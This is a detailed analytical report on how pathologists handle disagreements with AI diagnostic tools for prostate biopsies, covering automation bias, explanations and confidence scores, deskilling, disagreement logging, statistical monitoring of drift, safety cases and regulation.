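The drop in staining is similarly ambiguous. At the earlier rates, about 216 of the 604 cases would have had IHC, but only 126 did. Browning and colleagues suggest that the AI made pathologists more certain. If that certainty was justified, the hospitals avoided about 90 unnecessary rounds of staining, but in any case where it wasn't, pathologists skipped the test most likely to reveal the mistake. Staining a random sample of the cases that pathologists no longer thought worth staining would help settle this.

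The AI and the final report also conflicted less often in the concurrent phase. At sites A and B, they differed on whether a case was suspicious in 15 of 493 cases (3.0%), compared with 33 of 386 (8.5%) in the earlier second-read phase. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Pathologists may have moved towards an output they could see from the start, or they may have been unusually cautious in the second-read phase, when they knew a check was coming. Either would make the AI look more accurate in the concurrent phase.

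### Heatmaps and explanations

A heatmap shows which areas of a slide the AI's result was based on, so a pathologist should be able to check whether a flag came from a tumour or a pen mark. In principle this helps with both errors, because the pathologist has grounds to reject an incorrect flag and can see where to look when a flag is correct. The heatmap does not show whether the software classified those areas correctly.

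Pathologists also have to look at the AI's explanation. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pathologists, trainees and medical students to find dividing cells (mitoses) in 48 images of brain tumours, first without AI and then, at least three months later, with it. Participants could right-click any AI suggestion to open a card with a heatmap, confidence scores, the likely stage of cell division and similar examples.

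Three people hardly used the AI. Fourteen of the other 29 never opened a card. On average, participants opened cards for 14.5% of the suggestions and looked at them for about four seconds. Eight of the 29 kept the AI off most of the time and turned it on briefly for each image, which resembles a second read, though nobody had told them to do one.

Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes a survey by Evans and colleagues in which 70% of physicians in pathology said explanations raised their trust in the AI. This increase is desirable only if trust rises more for correct outputs than for wrong ones.

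*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested this directly, but with only five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The experts saw the AI's label and uncertainty score, then an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. On images where the AI was wrong but reported low uncertainty, the explanation had mixed effects. In four instances it made an expert more confident because it matched the expert's own doubts about the cell, which evidently made the wrong label more believable.

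A larger experiment found a similar risk among lay people judging skin conditions. DHInsights reports that written explanations from a language model improved accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger than with the other displays. Pathologists know far more about their subject and should be harder to mislead, but it is still worth testing fluent written explanations before hospitals add them to slide viewers.

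But expertise doesn't remove the risk. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging simulation, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which radiologists also followed wrong AI recommendations. According to the article, a recommendation is especially influential when it looks confident.

### Confidence scores and withheld answers

A confidence score should help the pathologist judge when to check more carefully. In the larynx experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the score was the difference between the AI's two highest probabilities. If the AI gave high-grade dysplasia 45% and cancer 40%, the score would be only 5%, meaning it had barely separated the two. A low score doesn't always stop less experienced pathologists from accepting the AI's answer, as the six cancers it mislabelled showed.

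In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer care, participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer when its displayed confidence was low, but their accuracy did not change significantly. High displayed confidence slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because participants relied too much on an AI that was right only about 80% of the time.

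High confidence scores can also be badly wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* includes an X-ray that the AI misdiagnosed with 99.3% confidence. A reader who had learned to check only cases with low scores would probably have accepted the misdiagnosis.

How the screen displays an AI score may matter more than the score itself. Mars's software put a red triangle beside any finding with a score of at least 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, 20% reported findings with scores just below that threshold and 48% reported those just above it, although the AI's evidence was nearly the same for both. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%.

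A tool could instead withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) criticises existing methods for lacking this ability, and cites earlier work by Olsson and colleagues in which software lists every likely diagnosis for a biopsy. They used conformal prediction, which works roughly like this:

1. Developers run the AI on slides with known diagnoses that it has not seen before, say 99 of them.
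2. For each slide, they subtract the probability that the AI gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the AI did badly.
3. They sort the results and, for 95% coverage, take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. On a new slide, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

If the AI gives adenocarcinoma 90% and squamous carcinoma 10%, the list contains only adenocarcinoma. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the list contains both, and the tool can leave the choice to the pathologist. The list will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average, but only if new slides resemble the original 99 slides. A slide with an unfamiliar tumour or from a new scanner does not meet that condition, so the tool also needs a separate check for unfamiliar images.

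Withholding answers protects pathologists from wrong advice but leaves them without help on the hardest slides. It may also prevent fewer errors than expected. Hiding the AI's labels on the six larynx slides could have prevented at most five missed diagnoses, because in the other 14 the pathologists had also missed the cancer without AI. A tool that withheld the label and sent the slide to a specialist might have prevented more.

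### More than one reader

Several readers are unlikely all to accept the same wrong advice unless it is very persuasive. If each of three people independently accepts it with probability *p*, the probability that a majority does is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 20%, the majority accepts the incorrect advice 10% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to rejecting correct advice, so voting could reduce both errors.

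Gu and colleagues tested this by combining the AI-assisted answers of randomly chosen participants. A group reported a mitosis if more than half of its members had marked it. Three doctors established the correct answers with the help of an antibody stain.

| | One reader with AI | Majority of three with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after being wrong alone | 77.9% | 85.2% | – |
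| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 73.5% | 96.4% | – |
| Reported mitoses that were real | 82.4% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| Real mitoses found | 81.7% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

Unlike reading order at Mars, voting improved both kinds of response. However, the 96.4% looks too high. A single reader gave in to wrong advice 26.5% of the time, so the formula predicts that a majority of three would give in about 17% of the time, but the observed rate was 3.6%. One likely reason is that the researchers counted a group as giving in only if its majority had been right without AI. The cells that a majority got right without AI were probably easier, so fewer people would be misled on them.

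The improvement in the share of reported mitoses that were real was statistically significant only with five or more readers, and even nine readers produced more false reports than the AI alone. The share of real mitoses found did not improve significantly. Participants had also received feedback on their unaided mistakes and could study it for two weeks before the long break, so some of their success with AI may have come from learning.

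Voting fails when most readers make the same mistake. When the AI in the lung trial named the wrong organ of origin, pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 48 of 56 readings, or 86%. If three readers each erred independently at that rate, the majority would be wrong 94% of the time. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it.

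Using several readers takes considerable time. One participant took about 23 minutes to read the 48 images with AI, so three would need about 70 minutes of working time, plus the effort of coordinating them. Gu and colleagues suggest using three readers when both the AI and the people are confident, and more for difficult cases. Given the shortage of pathologists, most laboratories could probably do this for only a small share of their work.

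### Training on the AI's mistakes

Telling people about an AI's accuracy seems to have little effect on how much they rely on it, and made no significant difference in the prostate experiment by Meyer and colleagues. Gu and colleagues displayed a prominent warning to trust one's own judgement, but single readers still abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers after wrong advice. The warning's effect is unknown because the study had no comparison group without it.

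Practice on real AI failures might work better. Before Articulate Pro began using AI on patients' cases, its 11 pathologists reviewed about 20 training cases, chosen to include good and difficult examples of the AI's output, but Browning and colleagues did not compare trained pathologists with untrained ones. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends exercises in which the AI is demonstrably wrong. Casu is chief medical officer of a company that makes pathology AI, and the recommendation is a reasonable but untested opinion.

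Pathologists trained only on examples of the AI's failures may learn to distrust it and reject more correct advice. A better set of examples would also include small cancers that the AI correctly flagged but pathologists dismissed. It would include cancers the AI left unflagged too, because wrong labels alone don't teach people to keep searching an unmarked slide. Unflagged cancers are especially relevant to Articulate Pro. At the end of the study, its pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, and all eight who answered the survey felt confident that most cases without flags would prove benign.

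A laboratory could also add test cases with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI output to practice worklists. This would measure how often each pathologist accepts wrong advice, but a reliable measurement takes many cases. A pathologist who accepts wrong advice 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 20 test cases. The laboratory would also have to keep the false outputs out of real patients' records. It is unknown whether such tests make pathologists safer in routine work.

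Trainees need a different approach because they are still learning to recognise disease. Chatzistamou (2026), in *The Most Important AI Skill?*, argues that they should examine cases alone before seeing the AI's suggestions. Trainees would follow this order to protect their developing skills, even where experienced colleagues read with the AI from the start.

### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI could weaken pathologists' unaided judgement, and so their ability to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

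The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

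Training with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. Their study was also retrospective and included only six endoscopists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective Norwegian trial of both effects, describes the existing evidence as scarce.

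There is even less evidence of deskilling in pathology. Casu writes that deskilling has been "documented across radiology, colonoscopy, and computational pathology alike", but the search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only the Polish study. *Pathology in the artificial intelligence era* names loss of skill as a risk, and *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* warns that long use of a good tool may narrow pathologists' attention to the areas it highlights. Both concerns are plausible. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* calls for researchers to assess carefully whether prolonged learning with AI makes people dependent on it.

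A hospital could test for skill loss by having pathologists read comparable sets of slides without AI before they adopt a tool and again a year or two later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had not used one. Articulate Pro did not include such a test. Skill loss would be easier to study with AI as a second read, because pathologists still diagnose every case unaided and a locked first diagnosis records how well they do it. In concurrent reading, they may get little practice without the AI, and a decline could go unnoticed until the software is unavailable or wrong.

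## Recording disagreements and monitoring the AI

A locked first diagnosis is of little use unless the hospital can later find it next to the AI's output for the same case. Articulate Pro's one change from benign to cancer, where the pathologist put off a stain until the AI's output arrived, is a good illustration of what a full record would contain. The details that Browning and colleagues published fill in most of it:

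| Entry | In this case |
|---|---|
| First diagnosis | Benign |
| AI output | Suspicious, with one tiny area marked |
| Software version | Paige Prostate Detect 1.2.0 |
| What the pathologist saw, and when | The label and the mark, after locking the first diagnosis |
| Extra test | IHC for p63 and AMACR |
| Final diagnosis | Grade Group 1 cancer |
| Reason for the change | The pathologist had noticed the area and was waiting for the AI before ordering the stain |
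| Later outcome | Active surveillance |

A record that omitted the first diagnosis would show no disagreement between the AI's flag and the final report. If the reason were missing, readers would conclude that the AI had found a cancer the pathologist had overlooked. Browning and colleagues report the reason as an anecdote, and a database containing only diagnoses and times would not have captured it.

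*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends also recording the scanner, the staining conditions and whether the image passed quality control. The record should also show the direction of any grading difference. The software in that study graded 47 of 109 cancers higher than the reference standard and only five lower, a tendency that a count of 52 disagreements would not show.

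Reasons for disagreement are the hardest entry to collect because typing them takes time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system for chest X-ray software. Readers who rejected an AI result had to choose from three reasons: incorrect input data, incorrect results or poor-quality results. Such a list is quick to use, but it has no suitable option for a pathologist who considers the AI's grade defensible and still prefers another.

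*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a more general standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artefacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software opens the record when it starts its analysis, so the log includes failed analyses, and the hospital can add outcomes months later. This suits prostate biopsies, where a repeat biopsy or surgery may later show whether the AI or the pathologist was right. But no field is provided for the clinician's judgement before seeing the output, so a pathology laboratory would have to add one.

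### Why hospitals often lack these records

The diagnosis and the AI's output usually sit in different computer systems. The laboratory information system holds the case and its signed report, while the AI platform holds a result for each slide. Jia and colleagues found that the three English hospitals had each connected the AI differently. One linked it to the laboratory information system and another to the specimen-tracking system. The third exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud.

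At one hospital, local rules barred the Paige system from receiving patients' identities. The hospital's software removed them before sending the images, and a separate tool translated messages between the systems. Pathologists opened the results through a link unique to each patient. An auditor studying disagreements has to match the results to patients again, then compare results for individual slides with a diagnosis for the whole case.

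A log that compares only case diagnoses can miss disagreements. Jia and colleagues describe a man in whom the AI flagged benign, inflamed tissue in one specimen, while the cancer was in another. In a second man, the AI correctly flagged a slide but marked benign tissue away from the 0.6 mm tumour. The log would show agreement in both cases because both men had cancer.

In a concurrent read, the pathologist doesn't make a separate diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Paige's viewer hides that output until the pathologist clicks a button, so a laboratory could record the time of the click. This would show whether the pathologist had studied the slide first, but not what they had concluded. To find that out, the laboratory could ask for a provisional diagnosis before the click in a random sample of cases.

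Articulate Pro avoided these problems by building its own data capture tool, a web application with a database. The tool ran on a server at one hospital, and the other two hospitals connected to it over a secure health service network. The tool stored case details without patients' names, stamped entries with the date and time, and kept an audit trail of each user's actions. It also timed pathologists' activities and stored the locked report during the second-read phase.

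People had to enter data into the tool by hand. Of the 47 cases the study excluded, 19 involved data-entry problems such as duplicate records, and 14 involved the AI platform. In a routine service, the AI platform and the laboratory system would need to fill in most of the record automatically, so that the pathologist enters only the first diagnosis and the reason.

### The safety case for Paige Prostate

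A hospital also has to decide which failures to look for. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. Railways, nuclear plants and the armed forces in Britain must produce safety cases, and so must English health organisations that introduce certain IT systems. Jia and colleagues built a safety case for Paige Prostate Suite at one of the Articulate Pro hospitals.

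They first mapped the route from biopsy to signed report. Then a team with clinical, machine-learning and safety expertise applied a method called SHARD, which takes each flow of information and asks how it could go wrong. Five guidewords prompt the search: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. "Early" produced nothing, since an early result does no harm. The other four produced eight hazards:

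| Guideword | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Cancer slide labelled not suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | Benign slide labelled suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | Right label, mark on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | Tissue map omits some of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | Tissue map includes benign areas as well | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
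| Incorrect | Tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | Gleason score discrepant with the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | Delayed output | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The team looked for causes by applying the same guidewords to the computer systems. Most hazards come from errors by the AI model. Matching a slide to the wrong patient can also cause a wrong label, and a technical failure can cause a delay.

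Some of these hazards arise only in use. The privacy step created a new way to mix up patients, and the hospital used the unique links to guard against it. The three tissue-map hazards come from a feature that the version authorised in the United States lacked.

The grading hazard is the only one the team defined by comparison with the reporting pathologist, which is why they called it "discrepant". In their example, the AI scored a tumour 4 + 4, while the pathologist saw mostly separate, well-formed glands at low magnification and scored it 3 + 4. No panel reviewed the slide, so a log should record such a case as a difference between two opinions. Filing it as an AI error would assume, without a review, that the pathologist was right.

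#### How much depends on the pathologist

Jia and colleagues list 27 controls for the seven hazards other than delay, counting a control once for each hazard it applies to. Seven are the manufacturer's testing of the model, and two are the unique patient links. The other 18 work only if the pathologist acts on them. They include training about the AI's failures, instructions that the pathologist makes the final decision, marks and maps to inspect, and stains to order.

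Once the tool is running and has matched the slide to the right patient, the pathologist is the only safeguard against a wrong label. Experiments in which AI gave wrong advice suggest that this safeguard is far from perfect. Jia and colleagues warn that repeatedly confirming the AI's results could make pathologists scrutinise them less closely.

The team also relied on pathologists' vigilance when they rated the severity of a misplaced mark as negligible, and said they would have to revise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide. In an earlier study, one pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the AI labelled the slide correctly but marked benign tissue. The tissue map now makes that less likely, and in the hospital's experience so far, pathologists have still found the tumour.

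Later results from the three hospitals also cast doubt on the team's rating of false positives as low probability, defined as "Unlikely to happen, rare, remote". The AI flagged something in 22 of 65 benign or PIN cases in the second-read phase and 13 of 127 in the concurrent phase. Assuming nine slides per case and independent errors, that is roughly 1% to 5% of benign slides.

If the team changed the probability to medium, the risk would rise from moderate to major on their scoring table, and they require mitigation for every major risk. That rating might be too severe, because the serious harm occurs only when a pathologist accepts the false flag, which is much rarer than the flag itself. To rate the hazard properly, a hospital would need good records of how often pathologists accept false flags.

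The safety case is also unfinished. It breaks the overall claim of safety into smaller claims, and Jia and colleagues mark all five of the lowest-level claims as still needing evidence from the hospitals' evaluation and safety teams. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige during the project.

### What moves the disagreement rate

The easiest figure to monitor is the share of cases in which the AI and the pathologist disagree, because it doesn't require a reference standard. But it can change for several reasons. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists new staining protocols, scanner upgrades and changes in the patient population among the reasons an AI tool's performance may drift. A software update can also change the disagreement rate suddenly, and the rate will fall gradually if pathologists start deferring to the AI more often.

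A laboratory can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Software update | Run the old and new versions on the same stored images |
| New scanner | Scan the same glass slides on both scanners |
| New stain | Stain fresh sections from the same blocks both ways |
| Different patients | Compare rates within each diagnosis and grade |
| More compliant pathologists | Compare the AI with locked first diagnoses |

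The Digital Pathology Association's recent guidance supports part of this approach. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), the guidance's lead author, Nathan Silberman, says laboratories should validate the scanner and the AI separately so they can tell which one is at fault. Small differences may still mean little, since Galen's labels varied even when Ibex rescanned slides on the same scanner.

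Stored images can reveal a change in an AI system's behaviour but can't show whether it is reliable on current patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that grade other clinical AI, makes this point about fixed cases and recommends pairing them with clinicians' review of fresh cases.

Two changes can also cancel each other out in the monitored figure. Suppose that the AI and the pathologists, working independently, would disagree on 8% of cases, and that the pathologists adopt the AI's answer in a quarter of those. The final reports then differ from the AI's output in 6% of cases. A new stain later raises the independent disagreement to 12%, but the pathologists have come to trust the tool more and now adopt its answer in half of those cases. The final reports still differ in 6%, even though the tool has become less reliable and the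 pathologists less critical. With locked first diagnoses, the laboratory would see the rise from 8% to 12%.

A change in how often readers agree with an AI can be hard to interpret. In a study by Luis and colleagues, four readers at each of two NHS organisations judged AI results on 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one site. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The readers may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking it. The study had no reference standard to distinguish these explanations, and it did not balance the sessions for difficulty. No individual reader's results crossed the limit for a confirmed change.

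The same system also monitored the images and the AI's outputs directly. It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had quality issues such as poor positioning. Such monitoring can give early warning, but unusual images don't necessarily make the AI less accurate. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large shift may be harmless, depending on where it falls relative to the AI's decision threshold. It also cites work in which recalibrating the AI could make its probabilities worse if researchers mistook a change in how common a disease was for a change in the images.

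### How long a change takes to show

A real change can take a long time to distinguish from random variation. Site A in Articulate Pro reports about 1,000 prostate biopsies a year, or 83 a month. If it ran the second-read procedure permanently and changed reports after adjudication at the study's overall rate of 5.4%, it would change an average of four or five reports a month.

A control chart plots the monthly rate against limits that random variation should seldom cross. The usual limits lie three standard deviations (σ) from the expected rate:

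σ = √(0.054 × 0.946 / 83) ≈ 0.0248

upper limit = 0.054 + 3 × 0.0248 ≈ 0.128

The chart therefore signals only if the rate exceeds 12.8%, which takes 11 changed reports in a month. If the true rate doubled to 10.8%, the expected number would be nine, still below the limit. The chance of a signal in any one month would be about 28%, and the chance of no signal in the first three months about 37%. Longer periods give tighter limits but delay the answer:

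| Period | Cases | Upper limit | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 83 | 12.8% | 28% |
| Quarter | 250 | 9.7% | about 70% |
| Year | 1,000 | 7.5% | over 99% |

A smaller hospital has a harder task. At site C's 400 biopsies a year, the monthly limit would be about 17%.

The monthly chart can't detect a fall in the rate of changed reports, because its lower limit is below zero. A month with no changed reports would pass as normal, even though it has only a 1% chance of happening at the usual rate. The rate would fall if pathologists began to lock the diagnosis they expected from the AI, or stopped taking disagreements with it seriously. The laboratory could add a rule that two months in a row with no changed reports prompt a review.

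The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that Luis and colleagues used accumulates evidence across cases. To detect a doubling in the rate of changed reports from 5.4%, each changed report adds 0.69 to a running score and each unchanged one subtracts 0.06, but the score never goes below zero. The score tends to fall at the normal rate but climbs by about 1.9 a month at the doubled rate, so it would reach a limit of 5 in roughly three months. A second score with the signs reversed can detect a halving, but would take about seven months to reach the same limit. The right limit depends on how many false alarms the laboratory will tolerate. Luis and colleagues set theirs by simulating 5,000 runs in which the rate stayed the same.

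The laboratory could also chart disagreements that require adjudication, which are more common than changed reports. In the second-read phase, they occurred in about 37% of cases. At 83 cases a month, the chart's upper limit would be about 53%, so a doubling to 74% would be obvious in the first month. However, a disagreement is a weaker sign than a changed report that the patient's diagnosis was affected.

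### Monitoring programmes so far

Few hospitals have yet published accounts of monitoring diagnostic AI used on tissue. One that has is Geneva University Hospitals, which process over 230,000 slides a year. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the hospitals built to find the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on stained slides. The tool analysed about 6,000 slides as a trial version from April 2024 and another 1,700 after full validation in March 2025. The hospitals require a monitoring plan and monitoring reports, collect pathologists' feedback, and make a named engineer responsible for long-term maintenance.

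ReachMD reports that a larger programme monitored image-quality software, which detects slide defects, for 20 weeks across more than 600,000 slides and found no drift. A laboratory that scans over 6,000 slides a day can spot drift much sooner than one that revises four or five prostate reports a month. The result doesn't show that a cancer detector would be equally stable, because detecting cancer is a different task.

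Other medical fields have more experience monitoring AI. Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four clinical settings, including an intensive care unit in Bern where an AI model warns of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of the logged alarms did come in the first hour. The hospital then stopped sending those alarms to doctors. Analysis of the log also uncovered a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory result grew older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A feedback button would have caught only the first problem, because users don't complain about missing alarms.

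The FAMOS study was a simulation on old X-rays, run on a platform made by Newton's Tree, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. The platform kept the raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team at the second site extracted it too late, so only one site has results for images and AI outputs. A hospital that takes three months to notice a change needs to keep its records for much longer than 30 days.

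These programmes are probably exceptions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. In *Working out AI validation and implementation*, Albert (2025) reported that the College of American Pathologists was preparing a laboratory guide that would cover monitoring and reporting.

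Waiting for staff to report harm is a poor way to monitor AI. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people seldom report adverse events involving medical devices, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI calls normal. In pathology, rechecking a random selection of cases where the AI and the pathologist agreed would serve the same purpose.

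### From an overrule to a software update

The hospital first audits pathologists' objections to the AI's output for patterns, such as false flags on inflamed tissue. It may be able to solve the problem itself by improving its staining or warning its pathologists. Otherwise, it has to send the examples to the manufacturer, which decides whether to act. The hospital can't adjust Paige Prostate itself, because the algorithm is the same at every site and stays fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version.

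This route is shorter in Geneva because the hospital owns the tool. When its developers retrained the software, they added 630 small image patches from 427 slides and handled ambiguous areas carefully so that the software would not miss infections. The hospital then has to judge whether its own update is safe.

When a pathologist overrules the AI, the expert's correction could be used as training data, but some of these corrections are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases called benign, Galen flagged about 40 cancers and 504 benign cases. At the rejection rates estimated from its reader study, pathologists would reject roughly 22 of the correct flags and 290 to 370 of the false ones.

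If the manufacturer labelled every rejected case benign, 6% or 7% of those labels would be wrong. The 22 mislabelled cases are cancers that pathologists overlooked once and then dismissed when the software flagged them. Training on these labels would teach the software to ignore the tumours it is meant to find. Accepted flags are no more reliable as labels, since nearly half of the readings that pathologists changed to positive in the reader study were of benign slides.

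Disputed cases need adjudication before they are used for training, preferably with stains or by experts who can't see the AI's output and be swayed by it. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* proposes reusing areas that its software wrongly called cancer or graded too high, but only with rigorous annotation and independent validation. It also warns against fitting the software to one laboratory's slides, or reducing sensitivity in order to eliminate every false alarm. For a borderline grade, even a careful panel can only give another opinion, so it might be better for the manufacturer to leave the case out or train the software to express uncertainty.

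Retraining isn't always the right response. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause first and setting thresholds in advance for issuing a warning and for suspending the tool. If blurred scans caused the errors, repairing the scanner is better than retraining the tool to handle blur. Each update should have a version number, a named person who approves it and a plan for returning to the previous version.

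Some evidence favours frequent updates. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a model updated in response to drift outperformed a fixed one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study did not involve tissue diagnosis, and the review does not cite it as support for continual updating without formal change control.

According to Jia and colleagues, an updated algorithm needs a new regulatory review under current rules, and pathologists need to learn how its failures have changed. The hospital also has to restart its control chart, because the old rate may no longer apply. If a manufacturer released an update every three months, a hospital the size of site A would see only about 250 prostate cases with each version. Even if the hospital knew the normal rate exactly, it would have about a 30% chance of missing a doubling of that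 rate before the next version arrived.

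## Rules and liability when the two disagree

Regulators in the United States and Europe require manufacturers to test AI tools and to design them for use under human control. They mostly leave laboratories to decide how to handle a disagreement. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the pathologist took reasonable care.

### American device rules and accreditation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets out the FDA's special controls, the conditions that Paige Prostate, Galen and any later device in their class must meet. The label must describe the tool as an adjunct, an aid to the pathologist's own assessment. It must also include instructions to evaluate the whole image to the usual standard of care and describe situations in which the tool may fail.

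The label must also explain how to resolve "device-related issues", but the examples given are cybersecurity problems and malfunctions. The rule provides no procedure for a pathologist who thinks a working tool has mislabelled a slide. For Paige Prostate, the FDA's summary, as republished by Innolitics, leaves the use of extra stains and colleagues' opinions to the standard of care.

The FDA's order in the Federal Register (2023) lists only two health risks for this class of device, false negative and false positive classifications, and relies on testing and labelling to control both. The required tests include a study of pathologists reading with and without the tool. If average accuracy falls with the tool, the study can reveal harm from misplaced trust. But the special controls don't require the manufacturer to report how many correct diagnoses pathologists abandoned, or how many correct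 flags they rejected. A tool can cause some of both errors and still improve average accuracy.

Laboratories have separate obligations under federal law and, in many cases, under accreditation by the College of American Pathologists. The College's 2019 teaching case, *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, explains that a laboratory must validate even an FDA-authorised tool before using it on patients. The medical director chooses the number of cases and the acceptable error rate. In the example, a laboratory tests a cervical biopsy tool on 200 old cases and accepts it because it exceeds the director's minimums of 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. These minimums limit the overall error rate, but pathologists still need to know what to do about an error in a particular case.

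Newitt (2026) reports that the College revised the digital pathology section of its accreditation checklist in December 2025, partly to keep up with AI. Laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality management systems. Path News Network's *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation* (2025) gives examples of what to monitor: system availability, scanning failures, and differences between pathologists' diagnoses on glass and on screen.

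*Revisited* (2026), a Discoveries in Health Policy blog post written largely by ChatGPT, lists "discordance reconciliation" among the things the College's inspectors may examine. It doesn't specify whether this includes disagreements with AI, and it is a weak source for what a checklist contains. The post also discusses a July 2026 proposal by the agency that runs Medicare to stop requiring a certified laboratory for some stand-alone software analyses. Under the proposal, a company could run such an analysis without a laboratory director responsible for validating it.

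A proposal in the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2024) would require laboratories to be able to rescan an image when the reading pathologist asks. Rescanning would help if blur had caused the disagreement, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about a clear image. A second scan can also change an AI label for no diagnostic reason, as Ibex found with Galen.

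### What the profession recommends

The guidance that Allerton discussed in *The Pathologist* in August 2026 is the Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026). Its 15 recommendations include oversight by a qualified pathologist, quality control and use of each tool only for its intended purpose, but none sets a procedure for when the tool and the pathologist disagree.

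The statement addresses disagreement only indirectly. It warns that users could come to treat a second-read tool as the primary reader. It also suggests that a validated AI tool may be appropriate when it is unclear whether a cancer is 3 + 4 or 4 + 3. The AI would then act as a further opinion, but the statement doesn't explain what should happen if the pathologist still disagrees with it.

Liron Pantanowitz, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Allerton (2026), in *Who Decides How AI Enters Pathology?*, that human oversight was important in defining when pathologists can rely on AI, when they can disregard it and how they should handle discrepancies. He was describing the job of departmental leaders, so each department would presumably write its own rules.

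Local rules can suit local staffing, and a hospital with one urological specialist can't copy the rules of a hospital with six. But a written rule creates a standard that a laboratory can fail to meet. The English hospitals in Articulate Pro did not adjudicate four grading disagreements that their protocol required them to. If a patient had been harmed in one of those cases, a lawyer could have cited the hospital's own rule. Laboratories therefore have a reason to write rules they can follow on a busy day.

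### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, diagnostic software must comply with the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Software for diagnosing cancer falls into the second-highest of the regulation's four risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation covers performance, instructions and monitoring after sale, but leaves the choice between conflicting diagnoses to the laboratory.

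The EU AI Act addresses the human side more directly. Under Article 14, the manufacturer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

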